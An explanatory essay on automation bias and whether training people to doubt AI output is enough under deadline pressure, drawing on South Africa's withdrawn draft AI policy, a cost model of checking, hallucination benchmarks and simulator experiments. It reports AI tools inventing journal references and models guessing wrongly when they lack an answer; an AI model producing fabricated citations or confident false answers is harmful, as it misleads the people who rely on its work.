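# Is training people to be sceptical of AI outputs enough when they work under time pressure?

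## Why being sceptical and checking are different things

Generative AI systems write text, code and references that read well but are sometimes wrong. Many organisations respond by teaching staff to doubt the output. Since the flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s, researchers have studied whether doubt protects people from a machine's mistakes, and courts were still writing rules on the matter in November 2026. The alternative is to change tools, workflows and rules so that checking an output takes little time or effort, is hard to skip and is clearly somebody's job. The choice matters most for people working to deadlines, who have the least time to act on their doubts.

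South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April because several of the works in its reference list did not exist. The government's news agency, SAnews, reported in *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) that he thought the most likely explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification".

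The false entries were few and looked real. News24 reported at least six among the 67 references in an 86-page document, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. TechCentral said they were attributed to real journals and to authors who had never written them.

By then, department officials had written and reviewed the draft, the ministry had intervened at several points, and Cabinet had approved it for publication. When a parliamentary committee questioned Malatsi on 26 May, he replied that nobody had raised red flags at any stage about undeclared AI use or the references. He added that, in hindsight, "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reported. In September he said that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft onwards (Schutters, 2026). The same month,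 Whitehead (2026) used the admission *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* as a headline. These statements can all be true, because reviewers can argue hard with the substance of a draft without looking up any of the articles it cites.

It is less clear why nobody checked the references. The department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told the committee that two officials, by then suspended, had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. She traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but did not confirm that the fictitious ones came from there. Officials also pointed to weak verification and gaps in the department's expertise. Neither Moonstone nor ITWeb reports anyone naming a deadline as the cause. A commentary in Stuff introduces the case with a team working "under intense time pressure", but offers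 no evidence that the South African drafters were short of time, though they may have been. The record supports the conclusion that a check was missing, but doesn't establish whether officials would have done one if they had had more time.

### What the terms mean

Scepticism is the belief that an output may well be wrong. Checking (or verification) is comparing the output with evidence from outside the system that produced it. Looking up the journal issue is a way to check a reference from ChatGPT, but asking ChatGPT whether the reference is genuine is not.

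A reviewer can be convinced that some of 67 references are invented and still pass all 67 because they don't know which ones are false. A clerk who trusts the machine completely would find the invented ones if the job required a working link for every entry. Even a small amount of checking would have helped a lot here. If exactly six references were false, and anyone who looked up a false one would notice, a person who looked up ten at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one, and about an 89% chance with twenty.

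Automation bias means using a machine's output as a substitute for looking at other available information. It leads to two sorts of mistake:

- A commission error is following wrong machine advice although contrary evidence was available. Keeping a reference that ChatGPT invented, when a search of the journal's contents would have exposed it, is an example.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

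Malatsi's remark about red flags describes something close to an omission error, except that the missing warning should have come from colleagues.

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong answers that people accept. If a machine gives 20 wrong answers among 200 and its user accepts 12 of them, over-reliance is 60%, even though the user accepted a wrong answer in only 6% of all cases. Someone who rejects every answer has an over-reliance of zero but also rejects the 180 correct answers. So a course that only makes people more distrustful can improve this figure without improving their decisions.

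People are under time pressure when they have less time for a task than they would choose to take, whether because of a timer, a deadline or their workload. A laboratory countdown may not have the same effects as a full inbox.

### Teaching doubt or building in the check

AI literacy training teaches people what AI systems do, how they fail and how to assess what they produce. The case for it is fairly strong. People are unlikely to look for a kind of failure they have never heard of, and many have had no training. The commentary in Stuff cites a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 61% reported no AI training. Designers can't foresee every route by which a false statement gets into a document, but people can apply their training to any document they handle. If the South African references did arrive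 inside a translated Chilean document, a source-link feature in the department's own AI tool might never have covered them, whereas an official who knew about invented citations might have grown suspicious.

The opposing position is that the organisation should make checking part of the work, because a course happens weeks or months before somebody has to decide whether to open a source, and by then other work due that day competes for their attention. A tool can put the source beside the claim. It can also include cognitive forcing, an interface step that requires the user to think or inspect before accepting an output. A workflow can refuse a reference that has no working link. The organisation can also create accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's decision or performance to somebody else. But required steps take time even when the output is correct, and people can complete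 a step without doing the thinking it is meant to prompt.

Malatsi moved some way between these positions within a month. In April he concluded that "vigilant human oversight" is critical. By the May hearing he described "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and argued that institutions go wrong when they rely on staff to disclose AI use without building any way to check what staff submit. The department's plans accordingly address both, with disclosure requirements and stronger verification, work with the National School of Government on guidance and skills, and an outside expert panel whose tasks include assessing the references.

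The disagreement over whether training is enough is mainly about why people skip checks. Teaching should help a great deal if they do not realise that the output may be wrong, but much less if they know this and skip the check because it takes more effort than it is worth to them.

### When a check pays

A small model makes the difference easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A check pays when

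**p × d × L > c × v**

where *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *d* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the loss that the checker would avoid by finding it, *c* the number of minutes the check takes and *v* the value of a minute, meaning what the person could otherwise do with it.

Suppose an output has a 5% chance of containing an error (*p* = 0.05), a ten-minute check finds four errors in five (*d* = 0.8), and a missed error loses £1,000. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × £1,000 = £40. On a quiet day, when a minute is worth £1, the check costs £10 and is well worth doing. At a deadline, a minute may be worth £6. The check then costs £60, and it is reasonable to skip it, even though neither the output nor the person's opinion of it has changed.

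| Situation | Benefit | Cost | Does the check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day (*v* = £1) | £40 | £10 | Yes |
| Deadline (*v* = £6) | £40 | £60 | No |
| Deadline, *p* raised to 0.08 | £64 | £60 | Barely |
| Deadline, source link cuts *c* to 2 | £40 | £12 | Yes |
| Quiet day, checker bears a fifth of the loss | £8 | £10 | No |
| Deadline, source link, checker bears a fifth of the loss | £8 | £12 | No |

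Training can raise *d* and change the user's estimate of *p*, but it can't change the machine's actual error rate. A user who believes that 1% of outputs are wrong sees a benefit of £8 and skips the check even on a quiet day. After learning that the true figure is 5%, the same user sees a benefit of £40 and checks. At the deadline, even raising *d* to 1 lifts the benefit only to £50, which is too little to justify the check. If *d* doesn't change, the user will check only if they believe that more than 7.5% of outputs are wrong, so training would have to teach them a false error rate, over 1.5 times the true one.

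A better approach is to train people to recognise where errors cluster. Suppose that 100 outputs contain five errors, and a trained user can pick out 25 suspicious outputs that include all five. Among those 25, *p* is 0.2, the benefit of a check is £160, and checking is worthwhile even at the deadline. This depends on errors having signs that a person can learn to spot, and invented articles attributed to real journals have few.

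Interfaces can affect both *c* and *d*. For someone fully responsible for the loss, the ten-minute check is worth doing only if a minute of their time is worth no more than £4. With a link straight to the source, the check takes two minutes and is worth doing up to £20 a minute. A good display can also raise *d* by showing the reader the relevant passage.

**Responsibility** affects *L*, which covers only the part of the loss that the checker would avoid for themselves, and that part may be small. South Africa lost most of a year. The formal withdrawal appeared in the Government Gazette of 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). As of late October, the new draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). Any single reviewer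 may have expected to bear little of that loss.

Several reviewers in a row can make this worse. If five people each expect a fifth of the blame, each sees a benefit of £8 and has reason to skip the ten-minute check. The benefit is also £8 if each expects to bear the full loss but assumes that a colleague has already caught four errors in five, which leaves *p* at 0.01. A document can therefore be signed by many people without anyone checking it. The last row of the table shows that even a source link doesn't make the check worthwhile when the checker has little at stake. At a deadline without the link, *p* would have to exceed 0.375 for such a person to have reason to check.

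**Workload** affects *v*, the value of a minute. The commentary in Stuff recommends that organisations set realistic time frames. In the example, lowering *v* from £6 to below £4 would make checking worthwhile again, even if people were still under some time pressure.

The formula also applies to less thorough checks. Suppose that a half-minute glance at a reference finds one error in ten. At the deadline, the glance brings £5 and costs £3, so it is worth doing, while the full check loses £20. Somebody under pressure might sensibly glance down the list, see the names of real journals and move on. Compulsory checks have this problem too, because people may treat a glance as the required check if the rule leaves *v* and *L* unchanged.

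People do not calculate this way, since they rarely know *p* and do not put a value on their minutes. The model shows only when skipping a check would be reasonable given what the checker stands to lose. It probably understates how often people skip checks. Participants in flight simulators followed computers that they had reason to doubt, and in work such as airport X-ray screening, people can become less attentive simply because what they are looking for is rare.

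### How often models still guess

This matters because *p* is not close to zero, at least for questions at the edge of what models know. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which was released alongside it (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The firm ranked Astra second among all models for general capability, so this weakness is not confined to cheap or outdated systems.

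The firm's page for the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the 59% rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined. The rate measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it does not have the right answer. Because it excludes questions the model gets right, it is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

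The published figures allow a rough lower bound on Astra's overall error rate in this test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and Astra scores lower, so Astra failed to give a fully correct answer to more than 21% of the questions. It answered 59% of those wrongly, which is at least 12% of all the questions, or roughly one in eight.

Even that number does not apply to office work. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test consists of 3,000 open questions, and the model gets no tools such as web search. The current version also leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. A model that can look things up may well do better on an ordinary task. But finished work can fail in more ways than a factual answer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried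 six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Some models guess much more often than others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both had guessing rates of 4% at certain effort settings. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score zero, and the small model LFM3-1.7B reached 8%. Declining still helps the person checking, because each time a model declines instead of guessing, there is one fewer false answer mixed in with the true ones.

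Better models should lower *p* further, which also weakens the reason to check for the errors that remain. With one error in a hundred outputs and the other numbers unchanged, the ten-minute check is worth £8, which is less than it costs even on a quiet day.

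## Flight simulators: people who doubted the computer and still followed it

In the 1990s NASA funded a series of experiments on what happens when a computer watches the instruments for a person. The psychologists Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, led the work. Cockpits, nuclear plants and hospitals were getting automated aids meant to reduce human error, and the researchers suspected that the aids also led to a new kind of error. Their experiments are a hard test of scepticism as a safeguard because the participants knew the computer could be wrong and had accurate instruments on the same screen.

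### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the first experiment. Eighty undergraduates each worked at a screen with four panels. In one, they used a joystick to keep a moving target around the symbol for their own aircraft. This task was continuous and needed the most attention. Another panel showed the aircraft's progress on a map, and students had to press a button as they passed each waypoint. A third panel held a set of gauges. When a needle entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the needle returned to normal. For half of the students, the last panel contained an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response. The others worked from the map and gauges alone.

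The researchers told the students who had the aid that it might miss events or give faulty information, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. After two practice runs, everyone completed eight trials of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all. The aid gave no message at six of these events, and at six others it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted.

On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and nine of the 39 in the analysis followed all six. Besides these commission errors, students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same events.

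| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | About 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The two middle rows are calculated from Skitka's error counts and totals. Students without the aid seem to have done surprisingly well on the missed events, given that they got nearly a fifth of the ordinary ones wrong. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counted any button press on a missed event, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. The same rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

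The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. But a student who obeyed every message and never looked at an instrument would have scored 88, and the real students averaged 88.67. Having a person monitor the aid therefore added less than one correct response per 100 events, even though the screen showed evidence of every failure.

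It is debatable whether the students were unreasonable. A review by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, reports an argument that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. The students' aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, slightly more than the roughly 84 that students managed without it, so relying on it made some sense. The reviewers respond that aircraft automation is so reliable that this rule would lead to almost no monitoring. The same problem arises as language models improve.

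### Their doubts were already too strong

Every student with the aid correctly recalled that the instruments were accurate. On average, they also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. They thought it failed about three times as often as it did.

This counts against the idea that people accept wrong outputs because they trust the machine too much. These students' estimate of *p*, in the formula for when a check is worthwhile, was already three times the true value. Training them to be more doubtful would have moved their beliefs further from the truth, and it is hard to see why overestimating *p* fourfold would have helped when overestimating it threefold did not.

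Doubt may still have made some difference among students. Those who estimated that more of the aid's instructions were wrong tended to follow fewer wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.44. (Skitka's discussion puts this the other way round, but the table of correlations is clear.) However, the students gave these estimates after the trials, and those who had looked at the gauges would have caught and reported more false instructions, so checking could have produced the doubt. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more commission errors, and this correlation was stronger, at 0.66.

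More specific doubts can change where people look, but with drawbacks. Mosier and colleagues describe simulations by Dixon and Wickens in which people controlled a drone with help from an imperfect fault detector. When the detector often missed faults, participants paid more attention to the raw gauges but neglected their other tasks. When it often raised false alarms, they began to ignore alarms, including true ones. Participants had learned from experience whether the detector tended to miss faults or raise false alarms, which is more useful than knowing only that it sometimes fails.

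Every student trial involved some time pressure, because gauge events lasted ten seconds and the joystick task never stopped, but Skitka did not vary either of these. The experiment therefore shows that people with little time will follow a computer they doubt, but not how much less they would have followed it with more time. Other work that Mosier and colleagues review suggests that workload matters. Parasuraman's group found that people monitored reliable automation less well when they also had other tasks. In a 2015 study by Dorneich and colleagues, airline pilots under high workload tended to accept a planning system's top plan, even though information was missing and the plan was not the best one.

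### Did they look at the gauges?

Someone who follows a wrong instruction from the computer may not have looked at the gauges, or may have read them and believed the computer anyway. Putting the evidence in front of people should help if they are not looking, but will do much less if they look and then dismiss what they see.

Skitka tried to separate the explanations with written scenarios, so nobody had to look for information. Seventy students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off in 18 versions of the story, which differed in the reliability figures given for the computer and the gauges and in whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

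Participants mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When the two sources were equally reliable, participants showed no significant preference for either. There was also no general preference for the computer in two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear plant. People did lean towards whichever source recommended acting, particularly if doing nothing looked dangerous. In the car scenario, this tendency disappeared when stopping meant pulling over somewhere unsafe.

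Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, and called this the most encouraging news from the studies, because an inattentive person is easier to help than one who discounts contrary evidence. The conclusion is plausible, but besides changing the visibility of the gauges, the scenarios removed the joystick and the ten-second limit and gave students the exact reliability of each source. Any of these changes could have helped people to choose well.

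*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), an article on the ethics of the subject, distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which people don't consult readily accessible evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Some cases seem to fall between the two. Manzey and colleagues measured how long participants looked at the information that would have exposed a failure. Those who made commission errors had spent less time on it than those who didn't, and Manzey suggested that they had looked at it without taking it in.

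People can therefore fail to use evidence even when a display puts it in view. When Singh and colleagues moved a monitoring task to a more central place on the screen, participants still made errors from poor monitoring.

### Pilots who knew that one message was not enough

Students taking part for course credit may not care much about an imaginary aircraft, so the researchers also ran simulator tests with professional pilots, who have years of training in cross-checking instruments.

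Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire would show up on five indicators besides the message from the crew-alerting system. During the flight, the system displayed a false fire message, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

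Mosier and colleagues wrote in 2017 that every pilot in a simulator study they published in 1998 had shut down a working engine because of a false alert. The pilots knew the rule they broke, had heard it again that day, and could state it correctly afterwards, so they would have passed a written test on the limits of automation.

Many did not realise they had skipped the check. Pilots tended to remember, wrongly, that other indicators had confirmed the fire, an effect the researchers named "phantom memory". It appeared again in a later study with two-person crews. The two crews that left the engine running were also the ones who correctly reported no other signs of fire. Phantom memory is a problem for any course that tells people to verify when they have not seen independent evidence, because someone who wrongly remembers seeing it will think they have complied.

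Pilots often credit mistrust with keeping them alert. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) collected comments such as "I use automation but I don't trust it", and one pilot reported treating the automation like "a student pilot". The foundation argues that deliberate mistrust makes pilots focus on monitoring the system instead of assuming that it works. This may well be true of some pilots. Treating the automation as a student is a working habit as well as a belief, since an instructor watches what a student does. But the evidence is pilots' descriptions of their own behaviour, and the questionnaire after the false fire warning shows that such descriptions can be very different from what pilots do.

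Equipment can also affect what crews do. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with a paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state. The article presents the extra shutdowns as another sign of errors that came with automation. It gives neither the number of crews nor the details of the emergency, so the comparison is weak evidence.

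### Training, prompts and a second person

Skitka's second student experiment tested three remedies at once. Of its 144 participants, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They used the same simulator, and the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions, this time over four trials. The experimenters told everyone that the aid was good but fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

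The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's messages against the instruments, as in the earlier studies. They told a second group that they must check every message. The third group also had to check every message, and was trained about automation bias: the researchers explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, and described omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

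Half the participants in each version also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. In the pairs, the pilot handled the joystick and buttons while the co-pilot helped watch for events. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring, and gave the co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other work.

Only training about the bias made a significant difference, and only to commission errors. People with that training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for people given the ordinary instructions and 3.31 for those ordered to verify. Training cut these errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but trained participants still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies reduced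 this significantly.

The final report's full text states that training reduced commission errors in students, though summaries of this research differ on which errors it reduced and whether it did so in students or pilots. The abstract of the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, also reports fewer commission errors, and no change in omission errors. The final report mentions a parallel study with professional pilots, but reports only that automation bias persisted in their crews too.

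Skitka reports that participants taught about the bias made fewer errors than those given ordinary instructions and those simply ordered to verify, and that both differences were statistically significant. A rough recalculation from the printed averages and spreads, assuming 32 solo performers or pairs in each training group, supports the advantage of 1.25 errors over ordinary instructions, but the advantage of 0.72 over the order to verify could easily be chance. It is therefore uncertain how much learning about the bias helped beyond a firm instruction to check.

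There is a fairly simple explanation for why training helped with only one kind of error. A message from the aid can remind a trained person to check the gauges. Nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event, so they can catch it only by scanning the instruments throughout, which takes attention away from the joystick task. The training did not make that scanning any less demanding. Staff who check the claims in an AI summary have a similar problem with whatever the summary left out.

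The "Verify" prompt failed, which should worry organisations that put a standing reminder under every AI answer. The prompt appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help anyone decide which ones to check. It also didn't reduce the work of checking. In the formula, such a prompt leaves *p*, *d*, *L*, *c* and *v* unchanged, and can only help someone who is willing to check but forgets.

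Adding a second person did not reduce omission or commission errors either. Two people who each missed 40% of events independently would both miss only 16% of them. Skitka had expected that a partner might help in this way, but also that people might make less effort when they share a task. The report cites an earlier experiment in which groups watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as individuals. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, which may have kept them from watching the gauges. The study can't separate these explanations, but real second reviewers usually have other work too, as the officials and ministers who passed the South African draft presumably did.

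### Making people answer for the result

If people leave responsibility to the aid, one remedy is to make them responsible again. Skitka and Mosier's group tested this by holding participants accountable.

Students whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of automation bias. Because the researchers imposed the accountability, the result is evidence that it caused the improvement. Mosier and colleagues' explanation is that people who expect to justify how they reached a decision look for more information and use it more consistently. They stress that the expectation has to come before the decision. Blame after an accident can affect whether people made a check only if they expected the blame beforehand.

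Imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then looked at the pilots' own reports and found that those who felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarises the paired student and pilot studies only in terms of how accountable people felt. The 2017 review recommends accountability as a remedy and cites the pilots who felt accountable, but does not mention that imposing it on pilots had no significant effect.

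The finding about felt accountability is a correlation, since pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots might both feel responsible and check the instruments, in which case an airline could not get pilots to check by telling them they are accountable. Checking carefully may also have made pilots more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. The experiment in which the researchers imposed accountability could have ruled out these explanations, but the difference there was not significant.

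That does not show that accountability is useless for professionals. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, and know that their own lives depend on the aircraft, so a researcher's request for justification may have added little. The students had much less at stake, which left the experiment more room to change their behaviour. Office staff who use AI could resemble either group. Someone whose name appears alone on a court filing is closer to the pilots, while the fifth reviewer of a long policy document may be closer to the students.

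It also matters what people are accountable for. The students did better when they were accountable for performance or accuracy. An employer who holds staff accountable only for finishing documents on time gives them a reason to skip checks.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the related failure to monitor a machine that usually works. They concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, occurs in both teams and individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions.

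The simulator experiments support this if "prevent" means eliminate. Participants followed more than two in five wrong instructions even after being told about this specific error, and training had no measurable effect on how they handled events the aid missed. They were trained just before the trials, so they had little time to forget what they had learned. The pilots' response to the false fire warning suggests that long professional experience does not eliminate the problem either.

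But training did have some effect in the same experiments. A short explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. If each error were serious, that reduction would be well worth a few minutes of training. The training was also very basic. Participants learned about the bias from a description and did not first experience the aid failing, which is a different kind of training with its own evidence. Skitka called the results "preliminary" and encouraging, and told Aviation Today that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate step available.

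The experiments also don't establish that changing the design works better than training. Skitka tested only one display change in the simulator, the word "Verify", and it did worse than training. The final report recommends more demanding changes, including systems that "encourage, if not demand" that people seek several sources before deciding, and computer messages that don't distract from everything else on the panel. The scenario studies give some reason to expect these changes to help, since people made good use of the gauges when the contrary reading was already in front of them. But none of the studies in the report tested such a system on people who also had to track a target and respond within ten seconds.

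## Process operators and recruiters: what training and warnings changed

Skitka's students learned about automation bias from a description. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology instead trained people by having them work with an automated aid and see it fail. Their experiments are probably the best evidence that training can make people check a machine more carefully.

### A space capsule with hidden gauges

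Participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Software kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. An alarm then came on and a clock showed how long the fault had lasted. The participant had to identify the cause and send the matching repair order, and a wrong order left the alarm on. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

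An automated aid called AFIRA announced each fault and gave a diagnosis. Participants could accept it at once or compare it with tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then remained visible for ten seconds. The researchers identified the readings needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis, usually two to four, and measured checking as the share of these that a participant opened before sending the repair order. Click records are more trustworthy than people's own accounts, given how many pilots remembered confirming a fire that never happened, but the records don't show whether people took in what they opened.

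### Meeting a failure instead of hearing about one

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, first taught 88 engineering students to diagnose the faults by hand. They then introduced the aid and told everyone it was highly reliable but not perfect. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), a shorter report of the same experiment, says the researchers also warned the students to cross-check every diagnosis.

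For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was false. Every student then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one that served as the test. The experiment therefore compared a warning alone with a warning plus one real failure.

| Students who followed the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
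| Warning only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Warning and one earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Experiencing one failure cut commission errors by more than three quarters, but only 11 students made the error, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, the probability of such an uneven split arising by chance is just under 5%.

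In the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and those who had only heard a warning opened 92.0%. The difference was statistically significant but small, since the warning-only group already opened nearly everything. The warning may have helped with that, but every student received it, so the experiment can't show how much.

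The early failure also made students trust the aid much less. Much of this doubt slowly wore off as the aid gave correct diagnoses, though they still trusted it less than the other group did. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, possibly because checking had become a habit. This differs from the flight simulators, where people doubted the computer but did not check.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that first-hand experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure" to automation bias. It did not prevent the bias entirely, as two of the 44 students who had experienced a failure still followed the false diagnosis. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

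### Trainees learned about one kind of failure

An aid can also fail by not announcing a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), with 24 engineering students and a similar simulation. For half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. The other half practised with an aid that announced every fault. Both groups knew that the aid could fail.

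When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The second group had also opened about a third more readings per minute while the aid was reporting no faults. This is a substantial improvement on Skitka's short explanation of automation bias, which had not reduced omission errors.

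The gap had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, which 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked. The first group had apparently learned about as much from one failure during the test as the second had from practice. The training may therefore help mainly by letting people experience their first failure where it does no harm.

The training showed no benefit against false diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. At the end of the test, 74% of the students followed a false diagnosis, split almost equally between the groups. The study was small enough to miss a modest benefit, but Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier Berlin experiment with the opposite pattern. Trainees who had met false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

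Bahner and colleagues regard such specific distrust as desirable, because people should be able to tell reliable functions from unreliable ones. But it makes training harder to design, since a course has to include every kind of failure that matters. If the same holds for language models, someone who has seen an invented reference in an exercise may start checking references but still not check what a summary has left out.

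### Opening the right reading and not seeing it

Some people in these experiments opened all the evidence they needed and still followed the aid. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students received 18 correct diagnoses from an aid and then a false one. Eighteen students followed the false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every necessary reading. The fault was not especially hard to identify, as 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

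Students who caught the aid's false diagnosis slowed down when the readings didn't fit it. The others spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked what the readings had shown. Six of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three recalled a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

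This resembles the pilots' phantom memory, but at an earlier stage. After a run of correct diagnoses, students expected each reading to agree with the aid, and some seem to have registered the reading they expected. Because the questions came afterwards, they may instead have read the figure correctly and then misremembered it to match their decision. Inattention is the better explanation because reading times were unchanged.

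In the formula for when a check is worthwhile, these students spent the time a check takes, *c*, but had almost no chance, *d*, of finding the error. An organisation that counts how often staff open a source may therefore overestimate how well they check. Training has to teach people to compare the source with the claim, because they can learn to open the source out of habit without comparing the two.

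### A warning and a notice of responsibility

Few offices put their staff through simulated failures. Warning people about errors or reminding them that the decision is theirs is much cheaper. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared these two messages in an experiment at the University of Graz, in which 93 participants played recruiters who used a dashboard to choose among job applicants. About 90% were full-time students, mostly in psychology, and only ten had experience in human resources.

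For each of two jobs, the dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third applicant because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' pages, which led to more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality. A further level contained transcripts of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot.

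All participants read basic instructions, and 28 of them read nothing else. Another 33 also read how the software produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that they must check all the relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

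The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened an average of 15.2 detailed pages, compared with 8.3 for those with basic instructions, a moderately large difference of 0.67 standard deviations. In the second task, they spent more time on the transcripts, clicked more there and opened more of them, with differences of 0.55 to 0.64 standard deviations. These four differences were the only significant ones among 18 comparisons of time, clicks and pages. The warned group spent about half as long on average on the applicants' main pages in the first task, so some of their extra checking may have replaced other checking.

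The warning did not significantly improve people's choices. People who were warned averaged 4.39 correct selections out of five in both tasks, while people with basic instructions averaged 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Some of the extra effort was probably misdirected, since all the significant gains in the second task were in the transcripts, where the planted errors could not be found. The task was also fairly easy, which left little room for improvement.

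The study could also have missed a real benefit. People who opened a larger number of detailed pages in the first task tended to choose better (correlation 0.49). If the checking caused the better choices, an increase of 0.67 standard deviations in pages opened should improve selections by about a third of a standard deviation. With these group sizes, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an improvement that small. The warned group's advantage in the first task was about that size, but it did not appear in the second task.

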